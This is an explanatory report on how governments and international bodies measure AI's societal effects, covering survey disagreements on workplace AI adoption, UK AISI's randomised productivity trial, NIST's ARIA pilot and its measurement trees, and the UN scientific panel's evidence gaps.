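# Government pilots of AI reporting and international standards for measuring AI's societal effects

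## What governments are trying to measure, and why there is no common measure yet

Governments want to know how artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting jobs, public safety, the environment and public life. A societal effect is a change in people's lives, work, institutions or environment that results from the use of AI. National AI institutes, statistical offices and international bodies gather evidence on these effects. Some of it comes from pilots, which are limited trials of a measuring or reporting method, run to find its faults before wider use. Few agreed measures exist, even for simple questions. Defensible estimates of how far AI had spread through American workplaces by the end of 2025 ranged from under a fifth to over three quarters.

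### Three objects of measurement

People who say they are measuring AI may mean what a model can do, how an organisation handles risk, or what happens to people and institutions once AI is in use.

A model's capabilities are the easiest to test because the tester controls the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, gives models hacking exercises graded by how much experience a human would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level exercises 50 percent of the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2026, UK AISI reported that newer models had exceeded its earlier trends in cyber tests. The institute cautions that success in a controlled task may not carry over to real settings, where cost, delay and the work of fitting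 a model into other systems matter.

An organisation's risk practices are the steps it takes, or says it takes, to keep its systems from doing harm. *Our First Year*, an account of the UK institute's beginnings by two of its leaders, Ilott and Leung, describes how 16 AI companies committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. An observer can count how many of them published a plan and check what each plan contains, but this doesn't establish whether anybody is safer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and experts, notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross certain risk thresholds. The developers define those thresholds themselves, with no standardised evaluation and no outside check.

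Effects on society are changes outside the laboratory and the company. The panel gives an example from the United States labour market, where employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others. It is hard to establish how much of the fall AI caused, because hiring also responds to interest rates, management fashions and the state of particular industries, and the observer controls almost none of these conditions.

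Evidence about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. For example, UK AISI found that AI models become more persuasive on political questions as they grow larger. Yet in the institute's randomised trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones to almost the same extent as people who searched the internet. The feared effect did not appear in that setting, although the institute adds that other studies found otherwise.

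The United Nations panel describes a chain that runs from the technology to access, adoption (people and firms building AI into their work), wider diffusion and finally economic outcomes. Figures on how many people use AI measure adoption, which is in the middle of this chain. AI can't have an effect unless it is used, but even heavy use may change little.

### What an indicator needs

An indicator is a defined quantity, measured the same way each time, that stands for something of interest. It needs a definition of what counts, a population to count it in, and a method for choosing who answers and weighting their answers. A baseline gives a starting figure for comparison, and repeating the measurement produces a series.

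The share of workers who use AI seems easy to measure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a research note from the US Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from the end of 2025: a Census Bureau survey of firms, a survey of individuals, and a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives. The polling company Gallup tracks the share separately and publishes its results in *Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares their figures. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, and large language models are the kind behind chatbots.

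| Figure | Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms, each counting once | AI in any business function | December 2025 | Allen |
| 41% | US workers | Own use of generative AI at work | November 2025 | Allen |
| 54% | US workers, by employer | The firm uses large language models | November 2025 | Allen |
| 78% | US workers, by employer | The firm uses AI of any kind | November 2025 | Allen |
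| 53% | US employees | Own use, a few times a year or more | August 2026 | Gallup |
| 16% | US employees | Own use, daily | August 2026 | Gallup |

Most of the gap between 18 and 78 percent probably comes from the choice of population and weighting. In an invented economy of ten firms, nine employ 10 people each and use no AI, while the tenth employs 210 people and uses it. The firm-level adoption rate is 10 percent, but the employment-weighted rate is 70 percent because 210 of the 300 workers have an employer that uses AI. If half of those 210 use the tools themselves, the share of workers who use AI is 35 percent. American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms and hold about 27 percent of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent and hold 56 percent. The largest firms also adopt AI the most.

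The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption rates. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". Allen reports that between the old series and the new one, the adoption rate rose by 159 percent, or 7.5 percentage points, in manufacturing and by 47 percent, or 10.6 points, in professional services. The old wording had also distorted comparisons with Europe, where firms appeared to be ahead of American ones. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the main European survey asked a broader question, which included uses such as marketing.

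Estimates of AI use also depend on how often a person must use AI to count as a user. In the survey of individuals that Allen cites, 40.7 percent of workers reported some use of generative AI at work, 35.2 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it daily. As a share of users rather than of all workers, the daily figure is about 30 percent.

Who answers a survey can affect its estimate of AI use. A worker may use a chatbot without the employer's knowledge. An executive may know the firm's plans but not how its staff work day to day, and may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. About one in ten respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Allen thinks none of these factors explains most of the gap between the surveys, and leaves open how large any bias from wanting to give a good answer might be.

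In 2023, when Gallup first asked employees about their use of AI, 21 percent used it at least occasionally, according to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). The August 2026 figure of 53 percent is two and a half times as high. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports Gallup's August 2025 figures as 45 percent for any use and 10 percent for daily use. Over the following year, any use grew by less than a fifth and daily use by more than half. People can therefore quote Gallup accurately to show either a plateau or a surge, depending on the starting date and the measure of use they choose.

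Surveys can easily fail to produce results that are comparable over time. In the third quarter of 2025, Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question about whether respondents' employers had introduced AI, and it had to warn readers against comparing later results with earlier ones. The Census Bureau also broke the continuity of its series when it improved its question. The executive survey behind the 78 percent figure had asked its AI questions only once when Allen wrote, so the figure is not yet an indicator of change over time.

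Surveys of AI use are more consistent about the direction of change than about the level. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed the surveys available a year earlier and found rates of 5 to about 40 percent among firms and 20 to 40 percent among workers. Every series with more than one date showed rapid growth. The existing data are enough for a government to tell whether use is rising, but not to compare itself with its neighbours or set a target.

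Even a perfect figure for AI use would measure only adoption, not effects. Gallup also asks employees about effects. In May 2026, among those whose organisations had introduced AI, 65 percent said it had improved their productivity, and 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done in their organisation. Their answers are opinions, since they cannot observe how they would have worked without the tools.

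### Why AI safety institutes took up societal effects

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, though some have since dropped "safety" from their names. The UK founded the first after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A year later, according to Ilott and Leung, ten such bodies belonged to an international network, which they use to compare testing methods. The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year. It looked mainly for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and acting without supervision, but its agenda included effects on society from the beginning. It continued studying them after it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

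The case for going beyond capability tests is partly scientific and partly practical. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal with authors at UK AISI, starts from the finding that such tests have limited power to predict risk in the world. It proposes a method for judging how vulnerable and how resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI, using indicators that researchers already use to assess societies. UK AISI gave the practical reason in *Navigating the uncharted* (July 2025): the greatest risks of new technologies have tended to come from how people deploy and adopt them, and there were no reliable data on how and why people use advanced AI, or to what effect.

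That post set out the remit of the institute's Societal Resilience team. The team monitors the deployment of the most advanced AI systems in different settings and gives the UK government risk assessments based on evidence. It selects risks that present or near-term systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that it believes it can track. Four areas met the test:

- critical overreliance, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend on AI for decisions and a fault spreads widely;
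- emotional dependence, especially of young or vulnerable people on AI companions;
- fraud and crime, where AI makes scams more convincing and easier to run in bulk;
- financial instability, where many AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) trade in response to one another.

A longer list of interests includes the labour market, the information people rely on, education, healthcare and justice. The third criterion, feasibility, affects the programme a good deal. A team that begins with harms it can feasibly track will learn about those first, and may not get to slow or scattered harms until later.

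The team planned to map where people use AI, study who is most vulnerable, build monitoring systems and test remedies. The monitoring work was meant to include developing "risk indicators", but by late November 2026 UK AISI had not published a regular series of them. Its listed work consists of single studies, including one on voters and chatbots, one on productivity in common workplace tasks and one on 177,000 tools for AI agents. The closest to a series is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute said it aimed to publish in "regular editions", though no second edition had appeared by then. The first edition contains figures that could begin a series. In a census-representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33 percent had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year and 4 percent did so daily. But the institute focused on effects closely tied to advances in capability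 and left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

Other institutes have chosen differently. The US counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now has "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI, in its name. Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concern security, above all cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the capabilities and adoption of foreign systems. They do not include work, wellbeing or the environment. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes societal effects in its research agenda, with headings for "downstream impact assessment" and for monitoring the AI ecosystem.

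### The UN panel's evidence gaps and the evidence dilemma

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to make regular assessments. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 contains the widest official list of what nobody can yet measure. It names areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

Experiments show that AI saves time on particular tasks, but the United Nations panel cannot say whether those savings add up to productivity growth across an economy. Forecasts differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly AI will be adopted and how quickly new kinds of work will appear. Researchers are also better at measuring lower costs for existing tasks than at measuring new goods and services, so the evidence may miss part of the gain.

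On labour markets, the panel compares the fall in young people's employment in the United States with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the contrast as a sign that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but some of the contrast could come from who was sampled, because the American figure covers one age group in exposed occupations and the panel describes the Danish result without any such limit. A shared indicator would help to separate the two explanations.

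AI is driving up demand for energy, water and minerals, but there is no standard way to measure and report the environmental effects from the making of a chip to its disposal. The panel counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some have no measuring tools, and others track only inputs, such as money spent or training courses held.

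The last of these gaps, how individual use leads to collective outcomes, may be the hardest to close. Researchers can record how long a person talks to a chatbot, or document a case of harm. They know little about how millions of such conversations affect civic participation, or a society's ability to agree on facts, over many years, because existing studies don't track cumulative effects. The panel's remaining examples are the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons and the effects of the global AI supply chain. It adds that the evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and the economic studies mostly from large firms and formal jobs. Indicators based on this evidence may not suit a country where most people work informally.

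These gaps contribute to what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either decide now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. The dilemma is sharper for societal effects than for capabilities. A tester can often run an old model through a new test, but nobody can go back and survey the workers of 2022, so a country that starts measuring late never recovers the missing baseline. However, a government that fixes a measure early may choose a poor one, as the Census Bureau's first question shows. The panel considers the dilemma serious but "not insurmountable". Its recommendations include continuous measurement after release, using anonymised usage data from developers, incident reports and outcomes that users report themselves. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

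### Four kinds of shared rule

Calls for "standards" in this field can mean at least four different things, and each would settle a different part of the problem.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts through its voting procedure. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). A formal standard might specify how a company should carry out an impact assessment, a structured study of how one AI system may affect people and society.

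National statistical offices rely on statistical standards, which are agreed definitions or methods that make figures comparable between countries. A shared survey question on business use of AI would be one such standard, and it would have removed much of the apparent gap in AI use between American and European firms.

A reporting framework is a fixed set of questions that organisations answer about themselves. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary one, the Hiroshima framework, for developers that follow the code of conduct written by the G7, a group of large advanced economies. Common questions make the answers easier to compare but do not ensure that they are true, and they produce information about risk practices far more readily than about societal effects.

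Best-practice guidance is voluntary advice. NIST is collecting comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with AI's help, and the institutes' international network has published key practices for evaluating AI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI says it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Those practices concern how companies build and control their most advanced systems, so a statistical office deciding what to ask employers about AI would need different guidance.

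## Controlled trials and field tests run by government institutes

Two government institutes have run pilots that test people and AI systems together. UK AISI gave a language model to half of a group of workers and compared their work with the other half's. NIST, the parent body of AISI's American counterpart, asked people to use or attack chatbots, then combined their opinions with those of expert reviewers into one score. Only the UK pilot had a comparison group, so only its results can be used to estimate how much difference AI made. The NIST pilot gives more detail about what goes wrong when people use these systems.

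### AISI's trial of AI and productivity

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to receive a treatment or not. The two groups should then be alike on average in skill, age and motivation, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the treatment. UK AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot in which the treatment was access to a large language model released in early 2025.

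AISI wanted results that would apply to many jobs, so it started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which breaks jobs down into activities that many of them share. O*NET sorts these activities into four categories: taking in information, mental processes, producing output and dealing with other people. AISI chose the activity in each category that appears in the most occupations. It then worked with experts, including the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, to write one task for each activity. People could do the tasks without specialist knowledge.

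AISI recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online service for recruiting study participants, and aimed for a sample representative of the UK workforce. It randomly assigned the four tasks, then randomly gave participants access to the model or withheld it. If each person did one task and the groups were equal, about 62 people did each task with AI and 62 without. All participants received a short tutorial on the research platform.

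AI graders marked all the answers against a scheme written for each task, and people marked some answers from both groups as a check. AISI reports the agreement between them as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb is to rely on ratings with an alpha above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from those with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

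The table gives the differences between the group with AI and the group without it. "Not significant" means the difference was too small to be distinguished from chance.

| Task | Quality (points scored) | Time taken | Points per minute | Grader agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | Not significant | Not significant | 0.822 |
| 2. Drafting and specifying technical devices and equipment | +23% | Not significant | Not significant | 0.919 |
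| 3. Organising, planning and prioritising work | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | 0.693 |
| 4. Interpreting information for others | Not significant | −42% | +102% | 0.841 |
| All four tasks | +25% | Not significant | +61% | |

Graders agreed least on the planning task, which asked for forward-looking proposals, while the other tasks had more definite answers. High agreement does not rule out a bias in favour of AI-assisted answers. If the AI graders added one point to every AI-assisted answer on a task where the average score was 10, they would create a spurious 10 percent gain, and alpha could still be high. People marked answers from both groups, so AISI could check for this bias by comparing human and AI marks within each group.

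AISI describes its results as preliminary. The sample was small, so every estimate is uncertain, but the institute considers the results broadly in line with other research.

### What points per minute measures

Points per minute is a participant's score divided by the time taken. AISI calculated its effects on a logarithmic scale and converted them to percentages. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms. If all three estimates come from the same participants, they should therefore obey a simple rule:

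points-per-minute ratio = quality ratio ÷ time ratio

On task 4, the group with AI took 42 percent less time and scored 102 percent more points per minute. These figures imply an estimated quality gain of about 17 percent (2.02 × 0.58 ≈ 1.17), but the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AISI's statement that AI did not improve quality on this task is therefore stronger than the data allow. The time saving alone would have raised points per minute by 72 percent (1 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.72), and the rest of the headline 102 percent depends on a quality gain that may not exist.

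By the same rule, the overall quality ratio of 1.25 and points-per-minute ratio of 1.61 imply a time ratio of 0.78, which means that people with AI finished about 22 percent sooner. The 61 percent gain in points per minute therefore includes a time saving that AISI did not find statistically significant by itself. The results are still consistent, because two uncertain gains in the same direction can combine into a clear one.

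Scoring work by points per minute also assumes that every extra minute adds the same amount of quality. In AISI's example, a score of 10 in five minutes counts the same as a score of 20 in ten. This assumption is doubtful for most office work, because people tend to earn the easy points early and two poor briefings are of little use to an employer who needs one good one.

If quality instead grows with the square root of time, doubling the time raises the score by 41 percent, and a fair measure of productivity is the score divided by the square root of the time. On task 4 this gives 1.17 ÷ √0.58 = 1.54, a gain of 54 percent instead of 102 percent. The overall gain falls from 61 to 42 percent. An employer who cared only about the finished work would look at the 17 percent rise in the task 4 score, and could not be confident that it was real. The trial's data can't show which assumption is right,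 because AISI measured only final scores and total times, not how each score rose. A later trial could stop participants at randomly chosen moments and mark their work so far.

The trial is weak evidence that AI fails to help with planning. AISI found no significant gain on the planning task and suggests that AI still does worse at open-ended work than at structured analysis. But quality rose 25 percent overall, more than it did on any of the other three tasks (22, 23 and about 17 percent). An average can't be larger than all of its parts, so the estimate for the planning task must have been above 25 percent, unless AISI calculated the overall figure in some other way or the groups were unbalanced across tasks. The planning task probably had a large estimated gain with an even larger margin of error, which less reliable grading would have widened.

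### How NIST ran the ARIA pilot

NIST describes its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), as a configurable environment for observing what happens when people use AI, and says it did not design ARIA for oversight or certification (*ARIA Program Overview*). The pilot round, ARIA 0.1, took place in autumn 2024. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (NIST AI 700-2) that five organisations submitted seven AI applications.

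Each application had to work in at least one of three scenarios. All three are harmless in themselves, and NIST chose them to stand for more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers.** The application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand for information that a system should withhold, such as personal or proprietary data.
- **Meal Planner.** The application suggests food that fits a user's diet and preferences. Mistakes here stand for the risks of personalised AI, including harmful bias.
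- **Pathfinder.** The application gives travel advice. Invented landmarks and impossible routes stand for false statements that a model makes with confidence.

Harmless scenarios make it easier to involve the public. But no scenario used real private data, so the pilot can't show whether an application that reveals the ending of a series would also reveal a medical record.

Every scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the application could and could not tell the user. An application could break it by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. A chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would therefore fail the spoiler test.

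NIST tested the applications at three levels. At one level, model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script. The meal planner's script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They included requests for a vegetarian version, a version safe for someone with a nut allergy, and food that was "the more raw, the better".

In red teaming, people tried to make the applications fail. The non-profit Humane Intelligence helped recruit them through an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. NIST told the red teamers to look for errors such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

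In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes. They began with a conversation on any topic. In each scenario, they then chatted until they felt they had the information they needed.

NIST collected two kinds of judgement on these conversations. The first came from seven trained annotators, who made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025). They recorded whether a guardrail had failed, whether the information was current and relevant, and whether the dialogue seemed natural. Of these annotations, 964 concerned risk and only 62 concerned the course of the dialogue.

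Even guardrail failures were hard to judge. In 741 direct judgements, annotators found a violation 185 times (25 percent), found none 445 times and could not decide 111 times (15 percent). In a smaller set of judgements that NIST labels "calibrated", they found violations in 49 of 267 (18 percent). Many of the dialogues came from people who were trying to cause failures, so neither violation rate applies to normal use.

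The testers supplied the other judgements through questionnaires. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as unhelpful to helpful. They also stated whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed. The questionnaires did not cover what testers did afterwards.

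### How measurement trees combine the results

NIST converted the results of scripted tests, attacks, expert labels and personal opinions, which do not share a unit, to a scale from 0 to 10, on which a higher number means more risk. Most of the published scores from field testers fit a conversion in which the best answer on a seven-point scale becomes 0, the worst becomes 10 and each step adds 1.67.

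NIST then combined the numbers in a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a branching structure with the data at the bottom, in which every point above summarises the points directly below it. The designers choose the branches and the rule for each summary, such as the average or the maximum.

These choices affect the result even when the data are the same. For example, suppose four data points have the values 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the designers pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 2, and average at every step, each pair gives 2 and the top of the tree is 2. If they keep the same pairs but take the maximum at every step, the pairs give 3 and 2, and the top is 3. If they instead leave 1 by itself, group the other three values and average at every step, the branches give 1 and 2.33, and the top is 1.67.

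The tree in the ARIA pilot produces a score called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Robustness here means that a system keeps working in a variety of real settings. NIST envisions an index that also covers safety, fairness and accessibility, but the pilot scored only "validity and reliability", roughly whether an application did what it was supposed to and kept doing it.

The result for one meal planner shows how the score arises:

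1. For the scripted tests, annotators' labels gave 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for failing to address the question, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for likely user dissatisfaction. The average is 6.30.
2. For red teaming, the annotators' labels averaged 3.74 and the red teamers' own answers averaged 3.05. The average of the two is 3.39.
3. For field testing, the annotators' labels averaged 3.56 and the testers' answers had a median (middle value) of 2.03. The average of the two is 2.80.
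4. The top of the tree takes the maximum of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80, so the CoRIx score is 6.30.

Using the maximum is cautious because good results in one setting cannot offset bad results in another. An average would have given this application 4.16. However, the maximum also tends to be the result with the largest upward error. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 at all three levels, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three measurements will then be about 3.85 on average. Because the pilot's samples were small, its scores could overstate risk considerably.

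### What the ARIA pilot found

Greenberg and colleagues publish scores for three combinations of model and task, based on annotations of 196 sessions and answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | CoRIx (highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV summariser | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
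| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst at a different level of testing. The travel planner did well in scripted tests but less well under attack. The TV summariser did worst with ordinary users, who found it unhelpful and incomplete. The meal planner did poorly in scripted tests but fairly well with users. A developer who had run only scripted tests would have worried about the meal planner but not the TV summariser, which is the pilot's best argument for testing with people.

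The meal planner's results have several possible explanations. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed. The application may have handled isolated prompts worse than real conversations. Or the prompts may have been a poor match for how people plan meals. Greenberg and colleagues leave the question open and note that the high scores came from small samples.

Some of the numbers depend heavily on the tree's rules. NIST summarised field testers' answers with the median. For the TV summariser, the five items were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which gives a median of 5.00 but an average of 3.33. Using the average would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46, and the overall score would then have come from red teaming, at 3.55.

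The applications scored the same or nearly the same on other items. In red teaming, all three scored 4.69 for low-value information, and in field testing they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three different products on three different tasks are unlikely to score so similarly, so these figures may reflect the small number of annotations or the scoring method more than the applications.

For these reasons the scores can't rank the applications, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them that way. The pilot did not calculate margins of error, and each application performed a different task. Even when applications share a task and a tree, the theory of measurement trees counts one as less risky than another only if it scores no higher at any point in the tree. The travel planner had a lower score than the TV summariser at every level of testing, but in field testing it scored slightly higher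 for guardrail violations (3.42 against 3.26). By this rule neither application counts as less risky than the other. A single score hides such conflicts, which is one reason to publish the whole tree.

Unnatural dialogue, unnecessary information and guardrail violations occurred in all three applications. Overall, users and annotators gave more favourable answers than unfavourable ones. These findings describe how the applications behaved in use, which is closer to a societal effect than a capability score is, but they don't show any change in people's lives. For example, a field tester who received a poor meal plan might have ignored it, or might otherwise have used a worse one.

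### Whether either pilot has grown

Neither pilot has yet become a regular measure. AISI says it is expanding the set of work activities and plans to test AI agents on the same tasks with little human help. The agent test would show which tasks AI can do by itself, which the pilot did not address. No results from the larger trial appear to be public.

Repeating the trial would be valuable because much stronger models have replaced the early-2025 model used in the pilot. If AISI kept the same tasks and marking schemes and changed only the model, the results would begin to form a series. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and found that some were already developing standard libraries of tasks and testing systems with recorded versions. Without these tools, researchers can't easily tell whether a new result reflects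 a better model or a different test.

ARIA has developed mainly as a method. The 2025 report described the procedure for one exercise. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, a guide to planning others, which outlines the components of an ARIA evaluation and makes the approach easier to reuse. In June 2026, NIST's resource page for the programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed only documents from ARIA 0.1, and no results from a later round appear to be public.

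The pilot report had also set out improvements NIST wanted to make. In ARIA 0.1, staff decided only after testing which questions would count towards validity and reliability. NIST intended to decide this while designing the questions, which leaves less opportunity to choose items after seeing the answers. It also planned to give some items more weight than others and to carry measurement uncertainty up through the tree. A country that wanted to compare scores from year to year would need to settle all of these first.

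NIST's plans for ARIA may make its results harder to compare. Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for the programme, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that future rounds would let agencies or industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. A hospital and a travel company have good reasons to want different scoring, but a government could not then compare their results directly.

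NIST's newer work involves a similar trade-off. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations. Another new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (NIST, 2026), uses the same data and scoring for everyone, but it tests models on data hidden from their developers and so measures capability.

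ARIA's red teaming has spread further than the rest of the method. Kennedy and colleagues describe a follow-up at a security conference in October 2024, where organisers chose red teamers from the 30 best performers in the ARIA contest. Late that year, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media and technology regulator ran an exercise on cultural and linguistic bias covering nine countries and languages. Participants in these events can find faults quickly, but because they are looking for faults, their results can't show how common those faults are.

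### What the designs show about cause

A trial such as AISI's measures uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) applies a standard social science framework to such trials. The criteria are whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, whether the treatment caused it, whether the test measures what it is supposed to, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. The paper adds a principle of openness, so that others can check and repeat the work.

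The main strength of AISI's trial is that it assigned access to the model at random, so differences in talent or enthusiasm should not explain the 25 percent gain in quality. But the trial measured the effect of having access to AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. Some people given access may have ignored the model, and some in the other group may have used a chatbot anyway. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of using AI. If only 80 percent of the treatment group used the model and nobody in the other group did, a 25 percent gain from access would imply a gain of about 31 percent among users.

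The study is weaker in how well its tasks represent real jobs. A single exercise represented all monitoring of processes, materials or surroundings, which could include both a nurse watching a patient and an engineer watching a turbine. AISI chose activities that it could turn into online tasks, and kept specialist knowledge out of them so that anyone could take part. But such knowledge may change how much AI helps. Experts may gain less because they have less room to improve, or more because they notice the model's mistakes.

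The ARIA pilot cannot show how the AI applications affected users, because nobody did the same tasks without AI. An application that gives wrong travel directions may still leave its users better off than a map or a search engine would. NIST could add a comparison group to a future field test at modest cost. The test would then provide causal evidence, as AISI's studies do, along with ARIA's detail about how conversations go wrong.

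### Why task results do not add up to an economy

AISI hopes its framework will eventually support estimates for the whole economy. It points out that the four activities in the pilot occur in all 412 occupational groups in the UK's official classification, but an activity can be part of a job and take up only a few minutes a week. AISI says it can't tell whether gains on separate tasks would make whole occupations much more productive.

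The trial provides only the speed gain. To estimate the time saved across the economy, a government would also need surveys showing what share of working hours such tasks fill and what share of the workers who do them use AI. As a rough example, if people do these tasks 61 percent faster with AI, the same output takes 38 percent less time (1 − 1 ÷ 1.61). If the tasks fill 20 percent of all working hours and half of the workers who do them use AI, the economy saves 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.38, or about 3.8 percent of its working hours. If they fill 10 percent of hours and a quarter of the workers use AI, the saving is just under 1 percent. The shares of hours and workers in both cases are hypothetical.

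Those surveys suggest that a simple average would mislead. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most American occupations and tasks where some workers use generative AI, fewer than half do. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 9 percent of American workers who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. AISI's trial gave people the model at random, but in the economy people and employers choose whether to use AI. If those who gain most adopt AI first, the trial's average is too low for current users and too high for later adopters.

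Saved time does not always become extra output. An official who drafts a report in half the time may still wait a month for a committee to approve it. Staff may spend the time checking the model's work, or take a longer break. A break can benefit the worker, but it will not appear in output figures.

Effects can also change over time. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a trial in which 573 consultants tried data science tasks outside their own skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on three tasks than those without it. Afterwards, without the tool, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions, so the gain depended on keeping it. A trial that measures a single task can't detect this, nor can it detect when a firm reorganises over several years and gains far more than its first users did.

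The hardest problem is that people compete with one another. Suppose half of the job applicants in a trial use AI to write their applications, and they win more interviews than the rest. If every applicant then uses AI, the number of interviews stays the same and the advantage disappears. The trial would have correctly measured the gain to those applicants, but its result would not hold for the whole labour market. The same could happen with sales pitches, grant proposals or legal claims. A trial could also understate the wider benefit, if cheaper work leads customers to buy more of it and firms to hire.

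Researchers can capture part of this by randomising whole firms or towns instead of individuals and following them for a year or more. Their measurements then include the effects of competition within each firm or town. But wages, prices and interest rates respond to AI across the whole country, in both treated and untreated places. Comparing the two groups cancels out the changes they share, which are a large part of what a finance ministry wants to know.

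## Observing how AI is used after release

In a trial, researchers decide who gets AI and what they do with it, but after release people decide for themselves, so a government has to observe what they choose. It can count software downloads, survey people, read public posts, or get records from the companies that run the models. Without a comparison group, these methods can't establish effects as a trial can, but they cover far more people and tasks.

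### Counting the tools that AI agents can use

To send an email or move money, an AI agent has to call a tool, a piece of software that connects it to another system. Since November 2024, developers have published many of these tools in a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. Much of this software is public, so UK AISI could study it without asking companies for their records. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

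Stein searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 candidate servers. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, and used a language model to filter out entries that were not servers. That left 19,388 servers.

The same model then sorted the tools into three types, using a scheme from AISI's American counterpart. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or steering a drone. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it 81 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7. Kappa was only 0.32 when they sorted items by type of work, so the results on type of work are less reliable.

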